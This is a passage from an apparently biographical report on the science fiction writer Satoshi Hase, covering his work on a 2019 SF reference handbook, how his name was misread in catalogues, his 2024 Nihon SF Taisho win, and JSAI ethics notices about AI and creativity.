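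He also helped to update a reference book for science fiction writers. Japan Book Bank's *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction for Scenarios* describes a 272-page handbook that SB Creative published in September 2019. The first edition, from 2011, was for writers of game scenarios, and the new one dropped "game" from its title. The handbook covers real and imagined technology, life sciences, space and the genre's standard themes, with notes on how earlier works have used them. The new edition added ten entries, more illustrations and scientific information up to 2019. Hase collaborated with the main author, who is a writer and translator and also checks settings for other people's productions. The catalogue entry calls Hase "Toshiji Hase", a second misreading of his given name, so an English search for "Satoshi Hase" could miss both the handbook and the 2017 discussion.

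### Since the 2024 prize

The last documented event in Hase's career is *Protocol of Humanity* winning the Nihon SF Taisho in February 2024. He may still be working, since he has left long gaps between books before, and much of his work during those gaps is barely documented in English.

His views on generative AI are also undocumented, although he had been writing about machines that make art since 2009. His latest documented remarks on AI outside his fiction are the two from May 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT's release. They concern the place of AI in society and don't address authorship or jobs.

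The JSAI has since taken up questions closer to those in his novels. The ethics committee's notices on the society's website include a 2022 symposium on AI, creativity and copyright, and an April 2023 message from the society about large generative models. The committee was still active in June 2026, when it posted proposals for the society's fortieth anniversary. Hase's name doesn't appear in these notices.
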